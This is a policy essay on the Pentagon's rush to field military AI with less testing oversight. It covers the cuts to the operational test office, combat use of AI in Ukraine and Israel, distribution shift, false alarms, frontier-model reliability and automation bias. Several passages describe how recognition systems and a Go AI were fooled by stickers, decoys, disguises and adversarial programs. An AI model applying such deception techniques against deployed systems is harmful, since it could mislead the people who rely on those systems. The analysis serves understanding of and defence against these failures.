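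Kane and Chaudhry also object that Trump made no office responsible for assurance and provided no money for it. This is partly right. Trump put nobody in charge of testing each system before units use it, and his memorandum does not mention the operational test office. But he did tell particular officials to write the test methods and a strategy for managing AI risk, and gave the National Security Agency, which handles codes and electronic spying, a role in both. The whole memorandum, including a planned test range for AI, depends on money from Congress.

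### Fewer people to oversee testing

In May 2025, more than seven months before the AI strategy, Hegseth ordered the operational test office to drop any function that was redundant or not required by law, and to cut its civilian staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examines what followed. Between January and June 2026, auditors compared staffing records from before and after the order and interviewed officials, including the "action officers" who each follow a set of weapon programs.

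Hegseth cut the office's authorized civilian posts from 126 to 30. Staffing had recovered to 45 by September 2025, according to Military Times. The number of programs the office oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 a year later, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. Some programs had finished testing, merged with others or been cancelled by the Pentagon, and the office decided that others no longer needed its oversight. It still had nearly four programs for each civilian post, compared with about two before.

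Action officers told GAO that they now had more programs to follow, programs in fields they did not know, or both. One gap in expertise was electronic warfare, which matters for any drone that has to work while the enemy jams its signals. The office also lost its directorate for emerging technologies, though new units for cyber and space grew faster than most others. The action officers said the cuts made troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls.

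The office often does not oversee programs that move fast. The Pentagon's "middle tier of acquisition" route skips some of the usual steps so that new weapons reach units sooner. The office received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee more of these programs, yet in February 2026 its oversight list included only 15 of about 110. Action officers worried that the armed services could use this route to avoid operational and live-fire tests that the law would otherwise require.

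This audit is good evidence that oversight of testing has weakened, but it covers all kinds of weapons, not only those that use AI. GAO found a higher risk of faulty weapons but did not confirm that any had reached troops. The action officers had reason to dislike the cuts because they had just watched colleagues lose their jobs, but they also know the work better than anyone else.

### Unfilled posts and a lapsed council

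The Pentagon calls its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy "responsible AI." According to GAO's October 2026 audit on AI, the Pentagon introduced this approach partly to speed up adoption, reasoning that people are more willing to use a system they trust.

Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that by February 2026 the AI office had filled only three of its ten authorized Responsible AI posts. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganization. The Responsible AI Working Council, which has brought together people from across the department since 2021, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of the audit, adds that during the gap four parts of the department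 had problems that the council could have helped with. Air Force officials, for instance, had trouble getting examples of good practice from others while building their own oversight system.

The council has resumed meeting but still has no charter, so GAO thinks it could lapse again. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were unfinished. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to write a charter and deal with the staffing problem.

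GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department, including the Army, the Navy and Cyber Command, about one use of AI each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that seven respondents said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know. Six had identified operational risks and four had not. Four said that none of their system's requirements matched the Pentagon's principles for Responsible AI. However, nine had set up an oversight body in their guidance or begun to do so.

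A Marine Corps office said it could not get the Responsible AI tools on classified networks, and an Air Force office said companies would not reveal enough about their models' data and algorithms. Both problems matter more now that the Pentagon wants to put new commercial models on classified networks every few weeks.

GAO cautions that the ten cases cannot represent the 378 that the Pentagon has counted. The survey also ran from June to August 2025, before Hegseth signed the strategy, so it describes how much oversight there was before the latest push for speed. Measuring the effect of that push would require another survey.

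### Ukraine and Russia test in combat

Ukraine and Russia test AI largely by using it against each other. A Ukrainian developer can send a new drone to a unit, hear within days what went wrong and send back a changed version. Since 2025, Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defense technology agency, has invited foreign companies to send weapons to the front in return for reports on how the weapons perform. Ukrainian units earn points for hits they can prove on video and spend the points on equipment, so weapons that work attract more orders.

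Fielding AI faster has produced real improvements. CSIS reported in 2025 that drones able to steer themselves hit their targets 70 to 80% of the time, compared with 10 to 20% for drones that need constant manual control. These figures vary a lot between units. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who flew hand-steered drones for Ukraine, wrote in War on the Rocks in 2025 that 43% of his team's sorties hit the intended target. Even at that rate, hand-steered drones miss more than half the time, so a new weapon does not have to be very reliable to improve on them.

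Russia learns in much the same way, though its armed forces have published little about how reliable its V2U drone is. In 2018, Russian military researchers were more candid about the Uran-9, a small, mostly remote-controlled robot tank that Russia had tested in Syria. Operators lost contact with it 17 times for about a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. The researchers concluded that robots like it would not be ready for ordinary combat for another 10 to 15 years. Wartime trials can therefore lead armed forces to field a system more slowly, if someone counts the failures and is free to report them.

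### Israel accepted a known error rate

Israel began using AI to propose targets before today's frontier models existed. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, said in a 2023 interview that one system had produced 100 new targets a day during the 2021 fighting in Gaza, whereas the army used to find about 50 a year.

In April 2024, the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported, based on interviews with six intelligence officers, that the army had expanded its use of another system, Lavender, after the Hamas attack of October 2023. Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants. Staff checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and found that it had identified about 90% of them correctly. About two weeks into the war, the army approved wide use of its lists. Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people, according to the officers, some of whom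 spent only about 20 seconds reviewing a name. The Israeli military disputed this account, saying that the system was only a database for comparing intelligence and that analysts checked each target independently.

If the officers' account is right, the army's test of Lavender was quick but statistically reasonable. A random sample of 300 is enough to put the true accuracy within about 3.5 percentage points of 90%. The result also implied that about 3,700 of the 37,000 people marked would not be militants. The army used the system anyway, so the weak point was the standard the system had to meet, and a longer trial might have changed nothing.

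Engineers also built new tools during the war. Israeli officers told The New York Times in 2025 that an Arabic-language chatbot had sped up their analysis but sometimes made mistakes, such as returning pictures of pipes instead of guns.

The Israeli army rushed to field AI because it wanted more targets, faster than its analysts could find them. A rival's AI had little to do with this, because Hamas had nothing comparable.

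### China has less combat experience to learn from

American officials mention China more than any other rival, but much less is known about what it has fielded. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Chinese military buyers and researchers were working quickly with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The state arms maker Norinco had shown a vehicle that used DeepSeek's technology and could drive itself on support missions. Tenders, patents and exhibits like this one are evidence of what a military wants, but they are weak evidence that its units have the technology and even weaker evidence that it works.

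Ukraine and Russia test AI in combat, but China has not fought a major war since 1979 and has to rely on exercises and simulations. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviews dozens of journal articles by Chinese officers and defense experts. The writers worried about poor data, weak testing and whether commanders could trust AI systems. They may have exaggerated to win funding, and the articles predate today's best models. But if their doubts are sincere and still common, China may be fielding AI more slowly than its rivals fear.

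### When field use works as a test

Armed forces can field AI quickly without testing it less. Hegseth's strategy calls for "continuous field experimentation", in which operators get a system early, report problems within days and soon receive an improved version. On this view, a force learns more by using a system than by testing it for years in peacetime conditions.

Skydio, a California drone company that also supplied the US Army, may have learned more from the war in Ukraine than it would have from years of trials without enemy jamming. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that Skydio's drones had struggled against Russian jamming, and the company's chief executive admitted that they had not done well at the front. Skydio's staff made repeated trips to Ukraine, and the company designed its next drone around what they learned.

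Armed forces learn most from field use when failures are easy to see and have minor consequences. When a drone misses a truck, its crew usually has video of the miss and has lost equipment worth a few hundred dollars. When a targeting system picks the wrong house, the strike looks like a success on screen because the bomb destroys the house it was aimed at. The force may not learn for weeks, if ever, that a family lived there. Ukraine's points scheme has a milder form of this problem, because it gives units a reason to submit videos of hits but not of mistakes.

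Field use is a poor substitute for a test range when errors are hard to see. A force that noticed only one in five of its wrongful strikes would, on average, carry out five by the time it noticed one, compared with about 1.1 if it noticed nine in ten. On a range, people can check every result against the truth, and nobody dies while they learn. Field use is still a good supplement when the range cannot reproduce the enemy.

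Officials at the Pentagon and three civilian agencies told GAO that they were not prepared to gather lessons from their AI purchases, because no policy required it. As a result, they were missing chances to share useful contract terms, including terms about testing. The Pentagon may be learning from field use in other ways, but the failure to collect lessons from purchases is not a good sign for a strategy that depends on fast feedback.

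A force can also hold a short, hard test first and buy in bulk afterward. The Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program runs competitions called Gauntlets. After the second one, the department planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the top performers (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*). A competition shows how drones compare with each other but may not reveal rare faults, which matter less for cheap drones that a person steers.

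### Whether competition was the cause

The Pentagon has less capacity to oversee tests than it had in 2024, but rivalry may not be the reason. Hegseth justified the cuts at the operational test office mainly by citing efficiency and projected savings of $300 million a year. The cuts were part of a much wider campaign, which eliminated about 78,000 civilian posts in 2025, or roughly 10% of the total, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*. Much of the work done in those posts was unrelated to AI or China.

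Some of the problems also predate the January strategy's language about a race. The Responsible AI council stopped meeting in late 2024, before Trump returned to office. In 2023 GAO urged the Pentagon to define and identify its AI workforce, and that recommendation was still open in September 2025. Some civilian agencies fail to collect lessons from buying AI even though they aren't competing with a military rival.

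Officials also want AI quickly for reasons other than military competition. Under Secretary Emil Michael has described using it to draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200, according to Fortune (2026). In 2026 the Pentagon hurried to replace Anthropic's models on its classified networks because of a contract dispute.

General cost-cutting does not fully explain the cuts to the operational test office, however. The office lost almost two-thirds of its civilian posts even after the partial recovery, while the department as a whole lost about a tenth. In a November 2025 speech, Hegseth promised to take more acquisition risk, which suggests that a wish for speed was at least part of the reason for the deeper cuts. Hegseth and Trump both said they wanted speed in order to stay ahead of adversaries. They may believe this, or they may be using a foreign threat to justify something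 they wanted anyway, and it is impossible to tell which from their public statements.

Records of individual decisions would be better evidence of whether competition was a cause. It was if the minutes show that the Barrier Removal Board waived a test because a rival was about to field a similar system, but it probably wasn't if the recorded reasons are mostly a vendor's schedule or a shortage of testers. The board's records would also show whether it has waived any safety tests.

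Comparing programs would also help show whether competition is the main cause of the shortened tests. If it is, the Pentagon should have shortened tests most for systems where a rival is close behind, such as drones, and least for payroll software. Similar cuts to both would suggest a general dislike of testing or a general shortage of money. Researchers could compare the Pentagon in the same way with a civilian agency such as the Department of Veterans Affairs, which is adopting AI without a military rival.

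If competition is making a government rush, the government should relax and restore some of the tests it dropped once it learns that its rival is behind. The United States did not relax in 1961, when it learned how few missiles the Soviet Union had. If convincing evidence appeared that China was struggling to field military AI, and the Pentagon still kept its 30-day rule and its smaller test office, competition would look more like the justification for haste than its cause.

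## Why military tasks are harder for AI than most civilian ones

Cutting tests does harm only if the tests would have found problems, so the third premise of the case against haste is that military work exposes weaknesses in AI. Several features of war make this likely. The enemy tries to deceive the software, and fighting may break out in terrain missing from the training images. Real targets are rare, and nobody may ever learn whether a decision was right. Whether an attack is justified depends on facts that no image contains. A strike also takes many steps, and an error at any of them can ruin it.

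Each of these difficulties also occurs in some civilian tasks. Fraudsters try to deceive banks, for example, and self-driving cars have to handle snow. Targeting is unusual because it combines them all. Programming has hardly any of them, since a computer can test new code in seconds and a programmer can undo a bad change, so success at programming is weak evidence that AI is ready for war.

### An enemy who tries to fool the software

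A recognition model learns which pixel patterns tend to go with the label "tank". Those patterns may have little to do with what makes something a tank, so an enemy who discovers them can add them to a harmless object or hide them on a real tank. In 2018 the computer scientist Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and a road-sign classifier mistook the sign for a speed-limit sign in 84.8% of the video frames they filmed from a moving car. A driver would still have recognized it as a stop sign. The researchers knew exactly how the classifier worked, which an enemy often would not.

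Adversaries can fool AI systems with simple tricks. Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds* describes a test in which US Marines spent several days walking around so that engineers could train a system to detect people. Eight Marines then tried to reach the sensor without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 meters, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. All eight succeeded, probably because the system had only learned to recognize people who were walking.

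Decoys fool people, and recognition software may be no better at spotting them. The Washington Post reported in 2022 that Ukraine's wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. In the US Army's first Scarlet Dragon exercise, in late 2020, soldiers and Marines used satellite images and algorithms to find a target that was an inflatable tank, according to Republic World's *US Army's Scarlet Dragon Experiments Revolutionize Targeting with Maven Smart System*. The organizers presumably wanted a cheap stand-in rather than a test of deception, but software that finds their inflatable tank may well pick out an enemy's as a target too. A colleague may notice when an analyst falls for a decoy, but a second copy of the same model will usually repeat the first copy's mistake.

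In *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea*, the war-gaming researcher Jacquelyn Schneider expects enemies to manipulate training data and users as well as models. It is hard to know how often such attacks work in battle, because both the attacker and the victim have reasons to keep them secret.

Medical imaging is easier in this respect because no opponent is trying to hide the tumors. A paper in the Modern War Institute's *MWI Autonomy Papers* (2026) groups X-rays with satellite images as material that algorithms can help to sort "if definable signatures exist", but an enemy works hard to remove those signatures. Spam filters and fraud detection also face human opponents, but a bank sees attempted frauds every day and can keep updating its software, while an enemy can save its best trick for the first day of a war. Fielding a system early gives a force practice against real deception, but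 it also gives the enemy longer to study the system.

### Unfamiliar terrain, weather and equipment

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. If nearly all the tanks in the training images stand on sand, the model may rely partly on the sand to identify them. Its accuracy then falls when tanks stand on grass or snow, a change that would hardly affect a person's ability to recognize them.

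Project Maven has long had trouble with algorithms losing accuracy in new environments. Its first algorithm went to the Middle East in December 2017. A week after combat trials began, it could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. Much of what the public knows about the project's later performance comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about it. In The Wire China's *Katrina Manson on How AI is Changing the Nature of War* (2026), she says that even algorithms that had become good enough in the desert fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green and the objects were different.

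Maven's algorithms failed again after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. They could not recognize tanks, or objects in snow, and detection scores fell to between 10 and 30%, Manson told The Wire China. The Maven team gathered new satellite images, including pictures of Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and had its suppliers retrain the algorithms. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes officers calling Microsoft and Amazon to demand better algorithms overnight. Scores recovered, and Ukrainian forces sometimes acted within seconds of an American detection. This supports the view that armed forces learn quickly by using a system, but the retraining took time, which a force may not have in the first days of a war.

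Even after this, Maven did worse than people. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, or 30% in snow, according to Bloomberg figures that the news platform Nordot repeated in 2024. These percentages are not exactly comparable, because the tests used different objects and probably different measures.

Recent evidence is less precise. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which runs Maven's image analysis, claims "high accuracy" in its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. It has also accredited two imagery models, one of them from Maven, under formal evaluation criteria, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*. Manson's 2026 account is less favorable. The Pentagon began a large effort in 2023 to collect images of Chinese ships, and it has shown its top general an algorithm that can recognize a Chinese destroyer,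 but the algorithms succeed only sometimes. On a vessel with one camera, a drop of sea spray can interrupt tracking. Automatic target recognition had not succeeded on the autonomous drones that Manson investigated. This is one reporter's account, and there are few published test results to check it against.

Retraining can also create new weaknesses. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues warn in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) that engineers who keep adjusting a model for one place may make it worse elsewhere. A weapon trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate parts of Europe could perform badly in East Asia.

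Better testing would have found some of these faults. Snow is predictable, and a few hundred winter images would probably have revealed the problem. Testers would have been less likely to foresee the metal cages that crews in Ukraine weld onto tanks to protect them from drones.

Some experts think delay is the greater danger. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank, argues in *Sensing the Threat* (2026) that computer vision is mature and that the failure to field it widely is "a strategic vulnerability". Before Maven, five people might watch drone video all day and still miss a lot, and the software later picked up people whom human screeners had overlooked. SCSP stresses two uses, detecting changes over wide areas and monitoring objects persistently. Detecting changes involves comparing a place with earlier pictures of it, which is probably less vulnerable to distribution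 shift than identifying an unfamiliar vehicle in a new country. Computer vision may therefore be ready to detect changes but not to identify unfamiliar vehicles.

A factory inspection camera records the same parts under the same lamps every day. Hospital software is more like Maven, because it may have to process images from a scanner unlike the ones that produced its training images. Self-driving taxis also face distribution shift, but a taxi company can choose a city and wait until its cars are ready, while an army may have little choice about where it fights.

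### Rare targets and false alarms

Useful military data are often scarce. The Maven team had access to several years of old drone video but could not use it, and then had trouble getting new footage labeled. Volunteers from the armed services labeled it inconsistently, and some became so frustrated that they wrote expletives on the images. The Wire China reports that NGA now has a $700 million contract for labeling alone. Spending more on labeling does not help when there are no images to label, as with a weapon that the enemy has kept hidden or a war between the United States and China.

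Small samples make testing less informative. If testers have only 20 images of a new missile launcher, a model that finds the launcher in all of them could still miss about 14% of launchers in use.

Even an accurate model can produce mostly false alarms when real targets are rare. Suppose a drone films 10,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets. The model detects 95% of the targets and wrongly flags 2% of everything else. That gives 95 true alerts and 198 false ones, so only about a third of the alerts are right. Changing the numbers shows what matters most:

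| Targets among 10,000 objects | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 2% | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 100 | 100% | 2% | 100 | 198 | 34% |
| 100 | 95% | 0.1% | 95 | 10 | 91% |
| 100 | 30% | 2% | 30 | 198 | 13% |
| 20 | 95% | 2% | 19 | 200 | 9% |

Detecting every target hardly raises the share of alerts that are correct, while cutting false alarms to one in 1,000 raises it to nine in ten. The last row could describe a later stage of a campaign, when the force has already destroyed most of its targets. The software is as accurate as before, but more than nine in ten alerts are now false because few real targets remain.

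A second sensor can help a lot. If a radar system has the same error rates as the camera and its errors are independent of the camera's, about 90 targets and four other objects will trigger both, so 96% of the joint alerts will be right. This is a good argument for the Maven Smart System, which combines more than 179 data feeds. But the errors may not be independent, because an inflatable tank with a metallic coating can fool both a camera and a radar.

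Processing more targets also means more errors, even at the same error rate. GZERO Media (2026) reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models, and about 5,000 afterward. If 2% of those targets were wrong, errors would have risen from 20 a day to 100.

Cancer screening also looks for something rare, so most women whom a mammogram flags do not have cancer. But doctors can check with another scan and then a biopsy, while a military may have only minutes before a missile launcher drives away. Online shops also look for rare events, such as a purchase, but a poor recommendation does little harm.

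### Feedback that comes late or never

AI has a great advantage in programming because it can find out quickly whether it was right. Developers let a model attempt a task many times, run automatic tests and train the model toward the attempts that passed. An agent in use can also run tests, read the error messages and try again. Some mathematics has the same advantage. AI's 2026 proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis was written in Lean, which lets a computer check every step. Parts of science are moving in this direction. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page lists a benchmark of 70 research tasks, each with its own tests.

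No automatic test shows whether a strike killed the right people, and the software that helps choose targets may be unable to judge the results. The Wire China reported that Maven's algorithms in Ukraine at first could not distinguish an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so they could not assess damage. A system with that fault might recommend striking a destroyed tank again.

Missed targets are even harder to learn from. In the example with 100 targets, the model misses five, which are among the 9,707 objects it did not flag. Analysts would have to check an average of about 1,900 of those objects to find each missed target. If they check only the alerts, they will learn about false alarms but not misses.

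The Maven team had no baseline for human accuracy, so it struggled to say whether algorithms were better or worse than people. Processing speed is useful and easier to measure, but it is not evidence of accuracy. In The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No-Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, a speaker involved in an imagery program calls processing speed the best measure of the program's year and reports that latency, or delay, had improved by 80%. The speaker also stresses that people have to train the system to make sure it is right.

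Banks also get incomplete feedback, because a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. But a bank can lend to a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse and see how many repay. An army cannot bomb a random sample of buildings, but it can have analysts examine a random sample of the images that its software did not flag. A force under competitive pressure may be reluctant to spend time on this.

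### Goals and laws that depend on context

Testing an AI system automatically requires someone to define the correct answers in advance, which is hard to do for attacks. The law of war forbids attacks on civilians, and attacks on military targets if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. An image doesn't show the military advantage or how much harm would be excessive. A bridge may be a lawful target while enemy tanks need to cross it, but not a month later. A man with a rifle could be a soldier, a police officer, a farmer guarding sheep or someone trying to surrender.

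Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes in *Army of None* (2018) a girl of five or six who walked around a sniper team in Afghanistan with some goats. The soldiers realized she was scouting for the Taliban, but nobody suggested shooting her. A machine that applied the legal categories literally might have treated her as taking part in the fighting.

AI's performance on such judgments is hard to measure because lawyers can disagree about close cases. A more basic problem is that commanders may not know how well the software recognizes objects. *Artificial Intelligence And War* (Kuntz, 2025) argues that the Pentagon lacks tools to predict how accurate and robust its algorithms will be, and that this puts compliance with the law of war at risk. A commander who does not know how often a model mistakes a bus for a troop carrier cannot properly estimate the danger to civilians.

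There is some evidence that models overlook details that change the answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) examined frontier models' errors on questions that are easy for people. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model had solved a familiar version of the puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of noticing what was different. The questions were not about war, but a military model would need the same kind of attention to notice that a warehouse has become a clinic.

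Context also affects how much error a force can accept. Manson told Bateman that planners expect to tolerate more errors in the Pacific than in a city. In a war, they might declare an area of sea hostile, give civilian ships time to leave and attack whatever remains. If ten fishing boats stayed behind, a model that wrongly flags 2% of civilian objects would flag 0.2 of them on average, compared with 200 in a city with 10,000 civilian vehicles. The planners' argument is reasonable if the civilians have left and the force can recognize its own ships.

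Content moderation has a similar problem, because the same video can be propaganda on one account and news on another, but a company can restore a post after an appeal. Commercial legal work is often easier to check because many of the facts are in documents. For example, Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of 120 legal tasks that compares the AI's work with the source documents. A military lawyer, by contrast, may have to advise on a strike before anyone has established the facts.

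### Many steps in a row

If each of the six steps of a strike independently succeeds 95% of the time, all six succeed only about 74% of the time (0.95⁶). For the whole strike to succeed 95% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.1% of the time.

Many of these failures would be harmless. For example, if nobody finds the launcher, there is no strike. The steps are also not fully independent. An officer may catch an earlier mistake, which makes the sequence more reliable than the calculation suggests. But a wrong label can mislead everyone who relies on it, and they may then carry out the later steps correctly, but against the wrong target.

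Programming tasks can have many more than six steps, but an agent can test its work along the way. Suppose each attempt at a step still succeeds 95% of the time, a test catches 90% of the failures, and the agent retries each of those failures once. Each step then succeeds about 99.3% of the time, and all six succeed 96% of the time. Good feedback is therefore a major reason AI can complete long programming tasks. Surgery is more like a strike, because a surgeon cannot undo a cut and try again.

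### How reliable frontier models were in late 2026

Maven's recognition models are specialized. There is much better public evidence about the reliability of the general-purpose frontier models that Hegseth wants in use within 30 days of release. Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 frontier models on 136 sets of four closely related questions. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers asked each model every question six times.

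The best five models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would answer all four versions of a question correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers out of 16. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure, from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Small differences in single-try accuracy became large differences on this measure. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but 29.4 points behind over all 16 answers.

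Asking the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, the same question again hardly helped. It was right 97.8% of the time on one try, and the chance of at least one right answer in four tries was 97.9%, because it nearly always failed on the same few questions. An officer who gets the same answer from such a model four times has therefore learned little about whether it is right. Changing the question is a better check, because when one of the 12 most consistent models failed on any of a question's four versions, it usually failed on only one. For a military image, the equivalent might be a second photograph from another angle.

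About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. Partly hidden objects, which are common in war, were involved in 16% of the failures. Longer reasoning did little to help on visual tasks. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency on them only from 66.8% to 69.9%, compared with a rise from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks.

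The models fail less often at ordinary questions than these results suggest, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong and did not allow tools such as web search. People answered the original question in each set correctly 90.8% of the time, which is below the best models' scores.

Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that beating the average person does not make a model safe enough, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. Kelly and colleagues found some support for this. The models had trouble counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy, but almost always got logical deduction right, where people did worst. Armed forces have procedures for catching the mistakes people usually make, but these may not catch a model's mistakes.

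Models also guess when they do not know a fact. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). When a model does not answer a question correctly, it gives a wrong answer, gives a partial answer or admits that it does not know. The "hallucination rate" is the share of these cases in which the answer is wrong. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

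Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67, roughly the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. It therefore answers about 12% of all the questions incorrectly and leaves about 9% without a full answer, so a hallucination rate of 59% does not mean that most of a model's answers are wrong. Artificial Analysis puts the lowest hallucination rate at 4%, for two Gemini 4 models. An officer who asks which unit occupies a building would be much safer if the model declined to answer than if it gave a confident guess.

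The result also depends on the test. When OpenAI announced an earlier Astra model in September 2026, it gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then changed the figure to 2% later that day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). An armed force needs to measure how often a model guesses on the subjects its officers will ask about.

### Which difficulties shrink as models improve

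These figures will soon be out of date. GPT-6 Astra scored 83.4% on the 16-answer measure, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4%. On visual questions alone, the score rose from 73.9% to 90.2%, so newer models avoid some errors that extra reasoning did not fix. Factual knowledge has improved quickly too. In November 2025, the best models gave only slightly more right answers than wrong ones on the hard questions in a test by Artificial Analysis (2025). By April 2026 the highest net score (right answers minus wrong ones) was 33, and it has since reached 67, even though Artificial Analysis has removed questions that had become too easy.

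Models will therefore probably keep becoming more consistent and better at vision. Tasks with many steps would benefit most, since raising the success rate of each step from 95% to 99% raises the success rate of six steps from 74% to 94%. Distribution shift should also cause fewer errors, because models with broader training will have seen more kinds of terrain and weather. Guessing is less certain to decline. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable models, still guesses often, so how often a model guesses seems to depend partly on how the company trains it.

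Making AI more capable may not stop enemies from deceiving it. In 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues showed that a program trained to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, an AI that plays the board game Go better than any human, could beat it in more than 97% of games. The attacking program was a poor Go player, but it had found positions that KataGo misjudged. Researchers tested several defenses in 2024, and newly trained attackers still beat them. War differs from Go, and today's models may be harder to fool, but an enemy can also use better AI to design decoys and search for weaknesses.

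Missing information is another limit. A better model can flag that a target record is old, but it cannot determine what has changed without newer information. It also cannot determine who is in a cellar that no sensor has covered. It might help with feedback, for example by searching local news and videos for signs that a strike killed civilians, but only if someone has recorded the deaths. However good the models become, lawyers will still disagree about how much harm to civilians is excessive.

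A newer or more expensive model can also be worse in some respects. GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis' overall index but 14 points lower on a test of questions about software, because it was more likely to leave out key facts. Google's flagship Gemini 4 Carbon was less consistent than the cheaper Gemini 4 Neon in Kelly and colleagues' tests. A unit that adopted a new model within 30 days because of its higher overall score might not notice if it left more out of intelligence summaries, unless the unit had tested it on that task.

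## Whether human approval catches the machine's errors

A fault that testing misses does no harm if somebody notices it before anyone fires. Officials rely heavily on this human review. CNN reports that Hegseth has assured senators that the Pentagon obeys the law and that people, not AI, decide whom to kill. But a person can approve a strike without being in a position to spot a mistake. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, compared autonomous weapons with targeting software that leaves the decision to people, and concluded that both affect the human role in targeting.

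### Approval and checking

Formal approval means that someone with authority agrees to an attack, perhaps by clicking a button. Checking the software's recommendation means comparing it with other information and being ready to reject it, though the records contain the same signature either way.

A check that could change the outcome needs time, independent information, skill and the authority to refuse. In the case of the missile launcher under the trees, an officer with ten minutes can do little if the only evidence is the picture that the model has already labeled. A live drone feed or a colleague who knows the town would help. The officer also has to know what a launcher looks like from above and what the model tends to confuse with one. None of this helps if a superior treats every refusal as a delay that the officer must explain.

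The need for independent information is easy to overlook because adding a second reviewer can seem to make approval safer even when both reviewers rely on the same information. Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets and 50 are wrong. A reviewer who catches half of the errors lets 25 through. A second reviewer who checks separate sources and catches half of the remaining errors leaves about 12. If the second reviewer instead looks at the same screen and reasons in the same way, all 25 remain.

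Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, describe two forms. In an error of commission, people act on wrong advice. In an error of omission, they fail to act because the machine raised no alert, as when nobody looks for a clinic next to the target because the software did not mark one. The opposite problem is algorithm aversion, in which people reject advice that is better than their own judgment. This can also kill people, for example when they dismiss a correct warning that the target building is now a school.

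Approval records alone make it hard to tell whether officers are checking the software's recommendations. Officers who approve 99% of them may be careless, or the software may be right 99% of the time. Airports deal with a similar problem by adding fake images of weapons to luggage scans and counting how many the screeners notice. An armed force could put known false targets in the review queue and, before any strike, remove the ones that officers approved.

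### What the experiments found

The largest experiment on this question, reported in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), tested 9,000 members of the public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The adult participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds with 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most of the real rounds, they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers told them that the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, and that this source had been extensively tested or was still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

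How often people changed their answers after AI advice depended on their knowledge of AI and experience using it. Those with the least background switched 20% of the time, compared with 25% of the time for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. Only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, so the estimate for the most knowledgeable people is based on a small sample.

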